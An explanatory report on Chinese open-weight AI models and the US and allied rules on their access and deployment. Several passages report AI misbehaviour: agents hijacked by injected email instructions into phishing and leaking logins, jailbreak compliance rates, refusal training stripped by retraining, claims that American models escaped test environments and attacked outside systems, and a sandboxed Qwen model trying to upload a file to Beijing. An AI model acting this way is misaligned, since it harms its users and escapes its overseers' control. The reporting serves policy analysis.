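# Chinese open-weight AI models and international rules on access and deployment

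## What it means to publish a model's weights, and which rules this affects

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The best-known American models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed. Their developers keep the weights private, and customers use the models through an app, a website or a programming interface (API). Since early 2025, a handful of Chinese companies have mostly published their weights instead. DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), and Moonshot AI (Kimi) have repeatedly released open-weight models that perform nearly as well as the best closed ones.

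Governments have begun to write rules on who may use advanced AI and what a company must do before it releases a model. A group of states could also agree on such rules. These rules depend heavily on the developer's control over its model, and a developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control. If the developer is in a country outside the agreement, the member states have no say in whether it publishes them.

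### What weights are and how a company releases them

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the fixed numbers used in that calculation. They are set during training, when a program runs the model over enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve the predictions. After training, the weights store what the model can do. The software that runs them is comparatively simple, and much of it is free, so anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

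A model's weights are ordinary files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026). That is a little over half a byte per parameter, and it fits on one consumer hard disk.

Kimi K3 is also a good example of how a release works. Moonshot first offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3*, 2026). It then posted a countdown on Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models, and 1,821 people were waiting with less than seven hours to go (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, after which developers could download, fine-tune and deploy the model (Ollie Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). Fine-tuning means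 training a finished model a little further to change what it does, at a small fraction of the original cost.

Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face has the model files, a licence and a few lines of code that download and start the model. Chinese companies often post the same files on ModelScope, a Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face. Other firms load the weights onto their own machines and sell access, so customers can use an open-weight model as a hosted service without dealing with its developer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran GLM-5.2 through outside providers rather than Z.ai, within about six weeks of the weights' release.

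The alternative is self-hosting on one's own or rented computers, and how feasible this is depends heavily on the model's size. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, puts the minimum for that model at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. Few individuals own such a machine, though many can rent one. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B is much smaller. If stored at the same density as the Kimi K3 files, its 35 billion parameters would take up about 20 gigabytes, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) lists support for several programs that run models on personal computers.

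Licences also differ. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, deploy and sell the model, according to 凤凰网科技's *智谱AI开源GLM-5.2* (2026). Qwen4-35B-A3B uses Apache 2.0, which is about as permissive. Z.ai wrote its own licence for GLM-5.3. Companies may still adapt the model and use it commercially, but an organisation with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must go through a security review before offering it to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Such a clause can bind a large cloud company, but it will not deter an anonymous user who has already decided to break the law.

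Hall points out in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that "open source", a term people often use for all these models, is imprecise because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves. Alibaba, for instance, offered the weights of Qwen3.8-Max under a custom licence, but *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* lists the model's training data and methods as undisclosed. Outsiders can run and alter such a model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what data it was trained on.

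### The main Chinese releases, January 2025 to December 2026

The dates below are those on which the weights became available, except where the company kept them.

- January 2025: DeepSeek published R1, the top open-weight language model for the next four months by the reckoning of *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*.
- 29 April 2025: Alibaba published eight Qwen3 models; Fortune (2025) covered the launch.
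- About April 2026: DeepSeek published V4-Pro, going by the release gaps that AISI measured.
- 17 June 2026: Z.ai published GLM-5.2, four days after opening it to paying subscribers.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot published Kimi K3.
- 14 August 2026: Alibaba published Qwen3.8-27B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026).
- 28 August 2026: Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which it had announced on 14 August.
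- By 5 November 2026: Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that day.
- 16 November 2026: Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a hosted model only and kept the weights, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
- 4 December 2026: Alibaba published Qwen4-35B-A3B.

In 2026, developers released the weights of the GLM and Kimi models between four days and about two weeks after the hosted versions. Until the weights are out, the developer is the only seller. The delay can also allow more safety assessment. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two extra weeks of assessment because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned.

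Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, which breaks the pattern of open Chinese models, though less sharply than the headlines suggested. It had also kept an earlier flagship closed, Qwen3-Max, which *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* describes. According to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*, Alibaba planned from the start to open the small and medium Qwen4 models one after another. Chinese models have generally been open over the past two years, but each company decides again with every model.

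### Why companies publish, and what users gain

The companies give away an expensive product to reach more users. Minxiao Chang (2026), in *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, saw the release as part of a wider effort to win users driven away by rising American prices. Z.ai's coding subscription cost a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans. Openness is also good publicity. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, thought Z.ai had rushed the model out on a Saturday to take advantage of researchers' anger at Anthropic, and wrote that Chinese labs had been taking every such opportunity for a year or two.

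Government support has helped Chinese open-weight models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) concluded that this support had played a substantial role, though it was not the only factor, and warned that it might not last. The draft export controls that China put forward in October 2026 appear to support that warning. The same brief found several strategies for making money from free downloads but called their long-term viability doubtful.

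A shortage of chips may be another reason to publish weights. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful training chips since October 2022, and a company without enough hardware to serve the whole world loses less by letting others host its models. This is an inference from the companies' position. On model design, Stanford HAI found that Chinese developers prioritize models that need little computing power and that others can deploy flexibly.

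Publishing a model's weights has considerable benefits for users, most of which AISI lists. A hospital or a ministry can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer. A firm can adapt it to a narrow task and then rely on it for years, since nobody else can alter or retire the firm's copy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. Security staff benefit too. Hall reports that after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because the commercial American models it tried first had refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

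Price is a weaker argument for choosing open-weight models than it was. AISI estimated that a long test run cost $46 on GLM-5.2 and roughly $85 on the closed Claude models it compared. But Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that Moonshot charges the same for that model on its own service as OpenAI does for GPT-6.1 Sol. Because the weights are published, another host can undercut Moonshot if its price is too high.

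### Which controls end with publication

Suppose the user of a closed model asks for help breaking into a company's network. The provider may have checked the user's identity before opening the account. A filter, often a second, smaller model, can scan the request and block it. If the request gets through, the model may still refuse because its developer trained it to. Another filter can scan the answer before it reaches the user. The provider can also monitor use, so its staff may notice a pattern over several weeks and ban the account. If the user finds wording that gets past all these safeguards, the provider can patch the filter or retrain the model for every customer at once, or in the worst case withdraw the model.

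If the same user runs the model from downloaded weights, there is no account to check or ban, nobody else sees the requests, and no filter runs unless the user installs one. Patches reach only the people who choose to download them. The developer can delete the files from Hugging Face, but not the copies people already have. The only safeguard left from the chain is the model's trained refusal, which the user can remove by retraining the model.

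Publishing a model's weights affects two kinds of safeguards differently. Service-level safeguards are the identity checks, filters, monitoring and bans around a hosted model, which are not part of the published weights. Model-level safeguards, such as refusal training, are included in the weights. AISI considers the loss of service-level safeguards permanent and adds that users with access to the weights can often undo refusal training easily.

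A developer that publishes a model's weights still controls the copy on its own service, and outside hosts can add their own filters and bans, so someone still oversees a good share of everyday use. Besides training a model to refuse, a developer can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of it. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). That should be harder to reverse than a refusal, because someone has to teach the model the missing skill. But if the developer later finds a dangerous gap in the training, it can't fix the weights it has already published, whereas it could fix a closed model the following week.

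Much of the danger also lies outside the weights. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, points to the "harness", the software that turns a chatbot into an agent able to open files and run code. The provider of a hosted service can limit what the agent may access, while people who host the model themselves set those limits on their own.

### Access rules, deployment rules and the question they raise

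An access rule governs who may use a capable model or hold its weights. In June 2026, for example, the United States restricted the export of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Lambert describes as an effective ban. A deployment rule governs what must happen before a model is released. A government might require an outside laboratory to test whether each new model can carry out cyberattacks, and forbid publication until the developer has dealt with the results. The extra assessment of GLM-5.3 resembled such a test, except that Z.ai itself chose it, ran it and judged the outcome.

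Suppose a group of member states adopts both rules as a common regime, but China does not join. Every developer in the member states complies, but then a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model. What do the rules still achieve?

In June 2026, while the AI world was, in Lambert's account, still reeling from the restriction on Fable 5, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 to its subscribers and released the weights within days. Anyone shut out of the American model could use GLM-5.2 instead, though it was less capable. AISI placed its cyberattack skills four to seven months behind the closed frontier. This lag, the time an open-weight model needs to match a closed one, is central to the dispute. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors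 elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. AISI in effect answers that even a few months are useful, because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards.

If comparable weights keep arriving, Stoica is right about the end state. The members' rules can then only delay access to an ability, and members who expect them to prevent it will be disappointed. The value of the delay depends on whether anyone uses the time and on the published model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. If that risk is small, members lose little when a Chinese company publishes, but their own restrictions also gave little protection in the first place.

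## DeepSeek R1 and the government bans that followed

DeepSeek R1 was the first Chinese open-weight model that governments in many countries tried to restrict. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, published it on 20 January 2025. A week later the company's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and regulators began to act within days. Nearly all their measures applied to the app or to government computers, and the weights stayed available on Hugging Face.

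### What DeepSeek published

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It has 671 billion parameters, too many for an ordinary personal computer, so DeepSeek also published six smaller models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It made these by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen models from Alibaba and Llama models from the American company Meta, using about 800,000 examples it had produced while building R1.

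DeepSeek explained R1's training method in a technical report. It had the model attempt mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusted the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Other laboratories could copy the method, although DeepSeek did not release the training data. It released R1 under the permissive MIT licence and explicitly allowed users to train other models on R1's outputs.

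American companies quickly began offering R1. Microsoft added it to its Azure cloud on 29 January, nine days after the release, and Amazon followed a day later. On 18 February the search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions on which R1's answers followed the Chinese government's line. By then, people who distrusted DeepSeek's service could use R1 through other companies.

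### Bans on the app and on government devices

Italy acted first. On 28 January 2025, its data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores the next day. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and on 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The order was based on privacy law and could apply only to a company that handles personal data, so it does not affect people in Italy who run R1 on their own computers and send DeepSeek no data. South Korea's privacy regulator also had the app withdrawn from local stores from mid-February until late April, though people who already had it could keep using it.

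Other governments restricted their own staff's use of DeepSeek. Taiwan told its agencies not to use it, and on 4 February Australia ordered all DeepSeek products, applications and web services off government systems. In the United States, Texas, New York and Virginia had imposed restrictions by the middle of the month, and Georgia and Kansas had bills before their legislatures, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Virginia's order, which Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek* dates to 11 February, went further than most. It barred state employees from downloading or using DeepSeek's AI on state devices. It also applied to contractors using state equipment and to anyone on a state wireless network, though a visitor to a state office could still open the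 app over a mobile connection.

Congress considered broader restrictions but passed little. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. It suggested barring federal agencies and contractors from procuring Chinese models, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'* reported. One Senate bill would have made executive agencies remove the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. That wording probably doesn't cover a copy of R1 that Microsoft hosts. Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill would have avoided that gap by banning imports of AI technology developed in China, which on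 its face includes downloading weights. Violations would have carried up to 20 years in prison, but the bill did not become law.

The US government did not ban DeepSeek across civilian agencies until 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered them to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove the ones they had. The order was dated 24 July and published on 20 October. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes the order as also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency must remove an American company's search tool if the tool runs on R1. Agencies could ask for exceptions within 60 days. The order excludes national security systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, a December 2025 law had already addressed DeepSeek's use in some of them.

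Most of DHS's reasons concern the hosted service: DeepSeek's servers are in China, the app collects personal information, and Chinese law gives the government extensive access to company systems. These reasons don't apply to weights on an agency's own server. For those weights, DHS relied on a vaguer concern that the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on the weights |
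|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek's handling of Italian users' data in its app and hosted service | None |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | New downloads of the app | None |
| Australia, February 2025 | DeepSeek products and services on government systems | Government systems only |
| Virginia, February 2025 | Use on state devices and networks | State devices and networks only |
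| Senate bill on executive agencies | High-Flyer's application and services | Probably none |
| Hawley bill, January 2025 (not law) | All imports of Chinese AI technology | Nationwide, on paper |
| DHS order, July 2026 | Procurement and use by civilian agencies, including third-party products | Civilian agencies only |

### The September 2025 tests

Most of the first bans came before any government had published a test of the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. According to a former State Department official in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, CAISI examined R1 within a week of its release, but the department withheld the results for months.

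CAISI published a full evaluation on 30 September 2025, summarised in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It used 19 benchmarks to compare DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an updated R1) and V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's API, so the results reflect what an American company would get if it hosted the models itself.

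In the hijacking tests, AI agents working on harmless tasks encountered malicious instructions designed to divert them. For example, an agent that reads someone's email may find a message telling it to forward the owner's passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

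CAISI also tried jailbreaking the models, which means wording a request so that a model answers it despite being trained to refuse. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. One of the American models cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's for similar performance.

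The hijacking result is the stronger argument for keeping these models out of offices, because the victim is an honest user who can't see the attack. The jailbreaking figures matter to a business that runs a public chatbot. They are much less useful for judging the risk from criminals, who can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, whether it is DeepSeek's or OpenAI's gpt-oss. The results are also dated. In 2026, CAISI reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had shown potentially better resistance to both kinds of attack in its tests than other Chinese open-weight models had.

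The Commerce Department presented the evaluation as proof of American dominance, which is a reason to read its summary with some care, but presentation can't explain gaps this wide. According to the same document, the bans had not held back adoption, and downloads of DeepSeek models on sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The increase was from a low base, and downloads don't measure the number of users, but the bans on the app plainly did not stop people from downloading the weights.

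### American proposals in 2026

In 2026 the American debate moved from DeepSeek to Chinese open-weight models in general. In June the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Red Lines* (2026), a threat assessment that counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which it denied. In September three US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale.

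*Red Lines* mainly assesses the risks. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a CNAS author, argues that a rushed ban would fail because it cannot recall downloaded weights, and proposes three steps. First, CAISI would test every important Chinese model and publish the results, on a budget of about $60 million a year. The government would then turn the tests into standards for what counts as a trustworthy model. These would be voluntary at first, though cloud companies and federal buyers could adopt them. Finally, the Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign information technology to bar American firms from hosting particular Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese APIs.

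That last step has two precedents. In June 2024 the department prohibited the products of a single company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it restricted a whole category, connected-vehicle technology from China and Russia. A rule on models could name developers, like the Kaspersky ban, or define a category of risky models and uses, like the vehicle rule.

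The article also argues that self-hosting does not make a Chinese model safe. It accepts that self-hosting keeps data from flowing to China, but points out that the model's behavior stays the same because it is built into the weights. The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects the CCP considers sensitive, a problem that a company would miss if it checked only where its data go.

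By mid-October 2026, Washington had neither imposed a blanket ban nor put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). The Entity List would have been a poor way to limit American access anyway, because it restricts exports to a company, not what Americans obtain from it. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Americans could download both. A Commerce rule of November 2026 also limits Chinese firms' access to American technology. It blocks Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips remotely, according to *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The rule may slow the development of future models, but it does not restrict those already published.

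Pending legislation is similarly limited. The No Adversarial AI Act would ban federal systems from using models from any "foreign adversary" country, but it had not passed when its sponsor promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). In September, Congress advanced a separate bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

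In November 2026 two House committees published a joint report with 12 recommendations. Among them, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure, systematic testing, and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models inside a product. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, but they concentrated on areas where the government already has a contract or a regulator.

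### The case against restrictions

In response, 179 AI companies sent a letter urging the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined it, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The signatories wanted American builders to keep access to models that the rest of the world can already use. Many of them have a commercial interest because they build products on such models or sell access to them, but restrictions would also put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. A Brazilian firm, for example, would keep using Kimi K3 while its American rival paid more for an alternative.

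*Regulate, Don't Ban* adds that distillation is an intellectual property dispute, so an American company with evidence can ask the International Trade Commission to exclude the infringing product without relying on national security law. It also argues that safety rules should apply regardless of a model's origin, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had recently escaped their test environments and attacked outside systems. It proposes testing whether every sufficiently capable model can carry out cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or escape human control, and admitting to the American market any that pass. China could hardly object in principle, since it screens models before their public release there.

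This rule is fairer than a ban by nationality, and allies would probably find it easier to adopt, but it is no easier to enforce. Under the article, a model would be withdrawn from the market if later tests revealed a flaw, but if its weights had been published, the order could be enforced only against hosts and vendors.

### Obstacles to banning the weights themselves

A ban on weights would first have to survive a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) that the First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive speech from abroad, including foreign propaganda. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it also protects computer source code. Whether it protects weights is much less settled, since nobody can read them as an argument. A ban would be most vulnerable if the government justified it by the model's political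 answers, because it would then target speech for its content.

Officials also suggested a declaration under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict foreign transactions. That law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 judges relied on the exemption when they blocked a ban on TikTok. The Commerce Department's powers over foreign technology rest on the same law. In January 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a separate statute forcing TikTok's sale or closure, largely because the app collected data on Americans. That reasoning hardly applies to a model that runs on an American server and sends no data to China.

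The practical obstacles are worse. The US government could order Hugging Face to delete a model, but ModelScope in China would still offer it and anyone with a copy could upload it again. A platform can recognise an exact copy by its digital fingerprint, but fine-tuning or compressing the weights changes the fingerprint, and renaming the model removes the obvious clue to its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the November report, acknowledges that tracing such derivatives is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

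Even with full disclosure, it is hard to say which derivatives are Chinese. R1 1776 is a Chinese model that an American company retrained, while DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model is a Meta model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on its own examples. A ban on models "developed in China" might cover both or only one, depending on how much foreign training the law allows. If training on a Chinese model's outputs counts as development in China, the ban could extend to American models whose developers used R1 to write some of their training examples.

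### What an importing state can enforce

Procurement is the easiest place to start enforcing restrictions. A government can require suppliers to list the models in their products, and stop paying a supplier that lied. The DHS order will test how well this works, because its third-party clause requires agencies to find DeepSeek derivatives in software they bought from other parties. Regulated industries are the next easiest, because banks and power companies have supervisors who can inspect their systems and could enforce a rule against Chinese models in sensitive functions.

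Large hosts may be the most important point of control. Khawam (2026) argues generally in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. A few American cloud companies serve many customers, and they currently check little. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Microsoft is the only major provider to publicly claim it has tested a Chinese model, R1, and Microsoft now states in its documentation that it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly. An order to drop Kimi K3 would matter because few customers own machines large enough to run it, and many would not bother to rent bare machines or find a foreign host.

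Enforcement is very weak beyond these places. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees they had paid Chinese developers nothing for the models they use, so investigators have no payments to trace. The committees learned of the use because they asked two large companies and both answered, but they cannot ask every small firm or private user. According to Udinmwen's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026), the DHS order does not cover private computers or personal use.

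All these measures mainly protect the people who would otherwise have used the model. They can keep a hijackable agent out of a ministry's email, and a group of states could apply them together, which would cover more large hosts than one state controls. The measures offer little protection against someone who wants the model for an attack. A criminal abroad can download the same weights and use them against an American hospital, even if every agency and cloud company in the United States has removed its copy.

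## Qwen: how widely developers use and adapt Chinese models

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most downloaded and most adapted open-weight language models in the world. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, put Qwen's downloads at about 55 times Moonshot's, although the largest models from Moonshot and DeepSeek attract more attention. Developers have also turned Qwen weights into well over 150,000 derivative models, many of them released under new names by publishers outside China. A government tracking the spread of Chinese models has to look for these derivatives as well as the originals.

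### How one release becomes many models

Alibaba had published more than 460 Qwen models by August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The smallest have about half a billion parameters and run on a phone, while the largest need a rack of servers. A developer can try an idea on a small Qwen model and move to a bigger one later without learning a new system. theCUBE Research expects this range to keep developers using Qwen longer than a single impressive flagship model would.

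Small models account for much of Qwen's download total. *ABLE* (2026), a paper on mapping how language models relate to one another, lists 8.3 million downloads for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.7 million for Qwen3-14B, a model more than twenty times larger. A model with 0.6 billion parameters can sort customer emails but would be of little help in a cyberattack. The download total is therefore a poor measure of how many people have a dangerous model.

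Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba published on 4 December 2026, illustrates how quickly a release reaches users. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few at a time. According to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), the model has 256 experts and uses eight of them, plus one shared expert, for each fragment of text. Only about 3.8 billion of its 35 billion parameters are active at a time, which makes it fast, but the computer must still hold all of them in memory.

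Quantization, which here means rounding each weight from the usual 16 bits to four, shrinks Qwen4-35B-A3B from 70 gigabytes to about 18, with some loss of accuracy. The model then fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, as 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reported. A day after the release, oaoage listed Amazon's and Google's clouds among the places that host the model. Alibaba says the model matches Qwen3.8-Flash, which has over a hundred billion parameters, on some tasks, according to 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

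Other people then make derivative models from the weights. Some fine-tune them on legal documents or a particular language, some only compress them, and some change them only to remove the model's refusals. Developers can also merge two fine-tuned versions of the same Qwen model. Both versions have the same number of weights in the same arrangement, so averaging them weight by weight often produces a model with some of the skills of both. Merging needs no training and takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The Apache 2.0 licence on many Qwen models allows people to sell derivatives under their own name if they keep the licence notices.

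### From Qwen3-32B to Singapore's national model

Singapore's national AI programme, AI Singapore, develops the Sea-Lion family of models for Southeast Asian languages, which most large models handle poorly. One of the Sea-Lion models is based on Qwen.

AI Singapore built Qwen-Sea-Lion-v4 on Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba published in April 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. AI Singapore continued the training on about 100 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of that amount, covering Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. It then fine-tuned the model on about eight million question-and-answer pairs so that it would follow instructions in these languages, and published the result in November 2025. It also added 8-bit and 4-bit versions for use on ordinary hardware.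 Alibaba's cloud division took part in the project, but the licence would have allowed AI Singapore to do all of this alone.

A company in Jakarta could in turn fine-tune Sea-Lion on its own customer conversations and build the result into an app. The app's users would have no reason to connect it with Alibaba.

Singapore got a national model for a tiny fraction of the cost of training one from scratch, but it can't inspect the base model's training data, and further training doesn't necessarily remove behaviour learned by the base model. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. This is one company's account of one test, on a different model from the one Singapore used. Developers who build on Qwen would still want to check for such behaviour, but most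 lack the time and staff.

### Counting downloads and derivatives

Most published figures are based on Hugging Face's records, but they differ widely because they cover different models, periods and sites. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows about 1,500 mainline language models and leaves out the small specialised ones that can dominate the totals. Hugging Face (2026) counts everything on its platform, including image and speech models. Constellation Research, CCPIT, the news service of China's trade promotion council, and 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026) give its later figures for Qwen. The available figures for the share of new derivatives are second-hand. AI CERTs repeats one from Stanford, and the website BestHub gives one that probably comes from *The ATOM Report*, since BestHub's download totals match the report's.

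| Date | Who counted | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Stanford, in AI CERTs | Share of new fine-tuned models with a Chinese base | About 63% |
| February 2026 | BestHub, probably from ATOM | Qwen's share of new derivatives | 69% |
| Year to spring 2026 | Hugging Face | Chinese share of downloads | 41% |
| March 2026 | *The ATOM Report* | Cumulative downloads of Chinese and American mainline models | 1.15 billion and 723 million |
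| August 2026 | Hugging Face, in CCPIT | Qwen downloads on Hugging Face | 2.045 billion |
| August 2026 | Alibaba, in Fortune | Qwen downloads worldwide | More than 3 billion |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face | 151,448 |
| End of November 2026 | Hugging Face, in 凤凰网 | Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face | More than 170,000 |

Alibaba's figure of three billion downloads is the least certain. Fortune reports it as the total for six months, and CCPIT as the total since the first release. If CCPIT is right, downloads from the Chinese site ModelScope, which Hugging Face doesn't count, could explain most of the gap between Alibaba's figure and Hugging Face's two billion. Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 derivative models, about twice Hugging Face's count, and ModelScope may explain part of that difference too.

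Sources also disagree about when Qwen passed Meta's Llama, previously the most downloaded family. AI CERTs dates this to September 2025. UC Today's *Mozilla Report* dates it to February 2026, when Qwen had 942 million downloads and Llama had 476 million. The earlier date is more plausible, because Qwen is unlikely to have passed Llama in the same month that it had nearly twice as many downloads.

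The derivative counts are more consistent. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. At that pace, the August total would have reached 171,000 to 174,000 by the end of November, which agrees with Hugging Face's later figure. The growth doesn't depend on frequent big launches.

None of these figures measures the number of users. According to the site AI World, the public download data include repeated downloads by the same person, and some people repeat downloads deliberately to make a model look popular. Much of the repetition has no such motive. For example, a company's program may set up a new test server every night and download the same model each time, adding 365 downloads a year for one user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records to remove duplicates and describes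 the public numbers as less precise.

Other gaps make the download counts too low. If a bank downloads a model once, copies it to a hundred machines and serves a million customers with it, Hugging Face records one download. It records nothing when people share the files privately. The counts also miss people in China who use Qwen through Alibaba's own apps, possibly a great many.

Derivative counts can also be too low or too high. Hugging Face relies largely on uploaders to name the base model, so a developer who would rather not mention Alibaba can leave that field blank. Many of the derivatives that are counted are only compressed copies. Unsloth, a community account that publishes such copies in bulk, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site. Software agents now create models and other projects too. 凤凰网 reports that about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September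 2026 came from programs that identified themselves as AI agents. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tries to exclude junk uploads by counting only derivatives with more than five downloads. Qwen's share still grew throughout 2025 on that measure, so junk uploads don't explain its lead.

### Token use on OpenRouter

Token counts measure use better than downloads do, because a model that someone downloads but never runs processes no tokens. Few companies publish their counts, but OpenRouter does. This American service lets developers send requests to hundreds of open and closed models with a single account, and it ranks the models by use.

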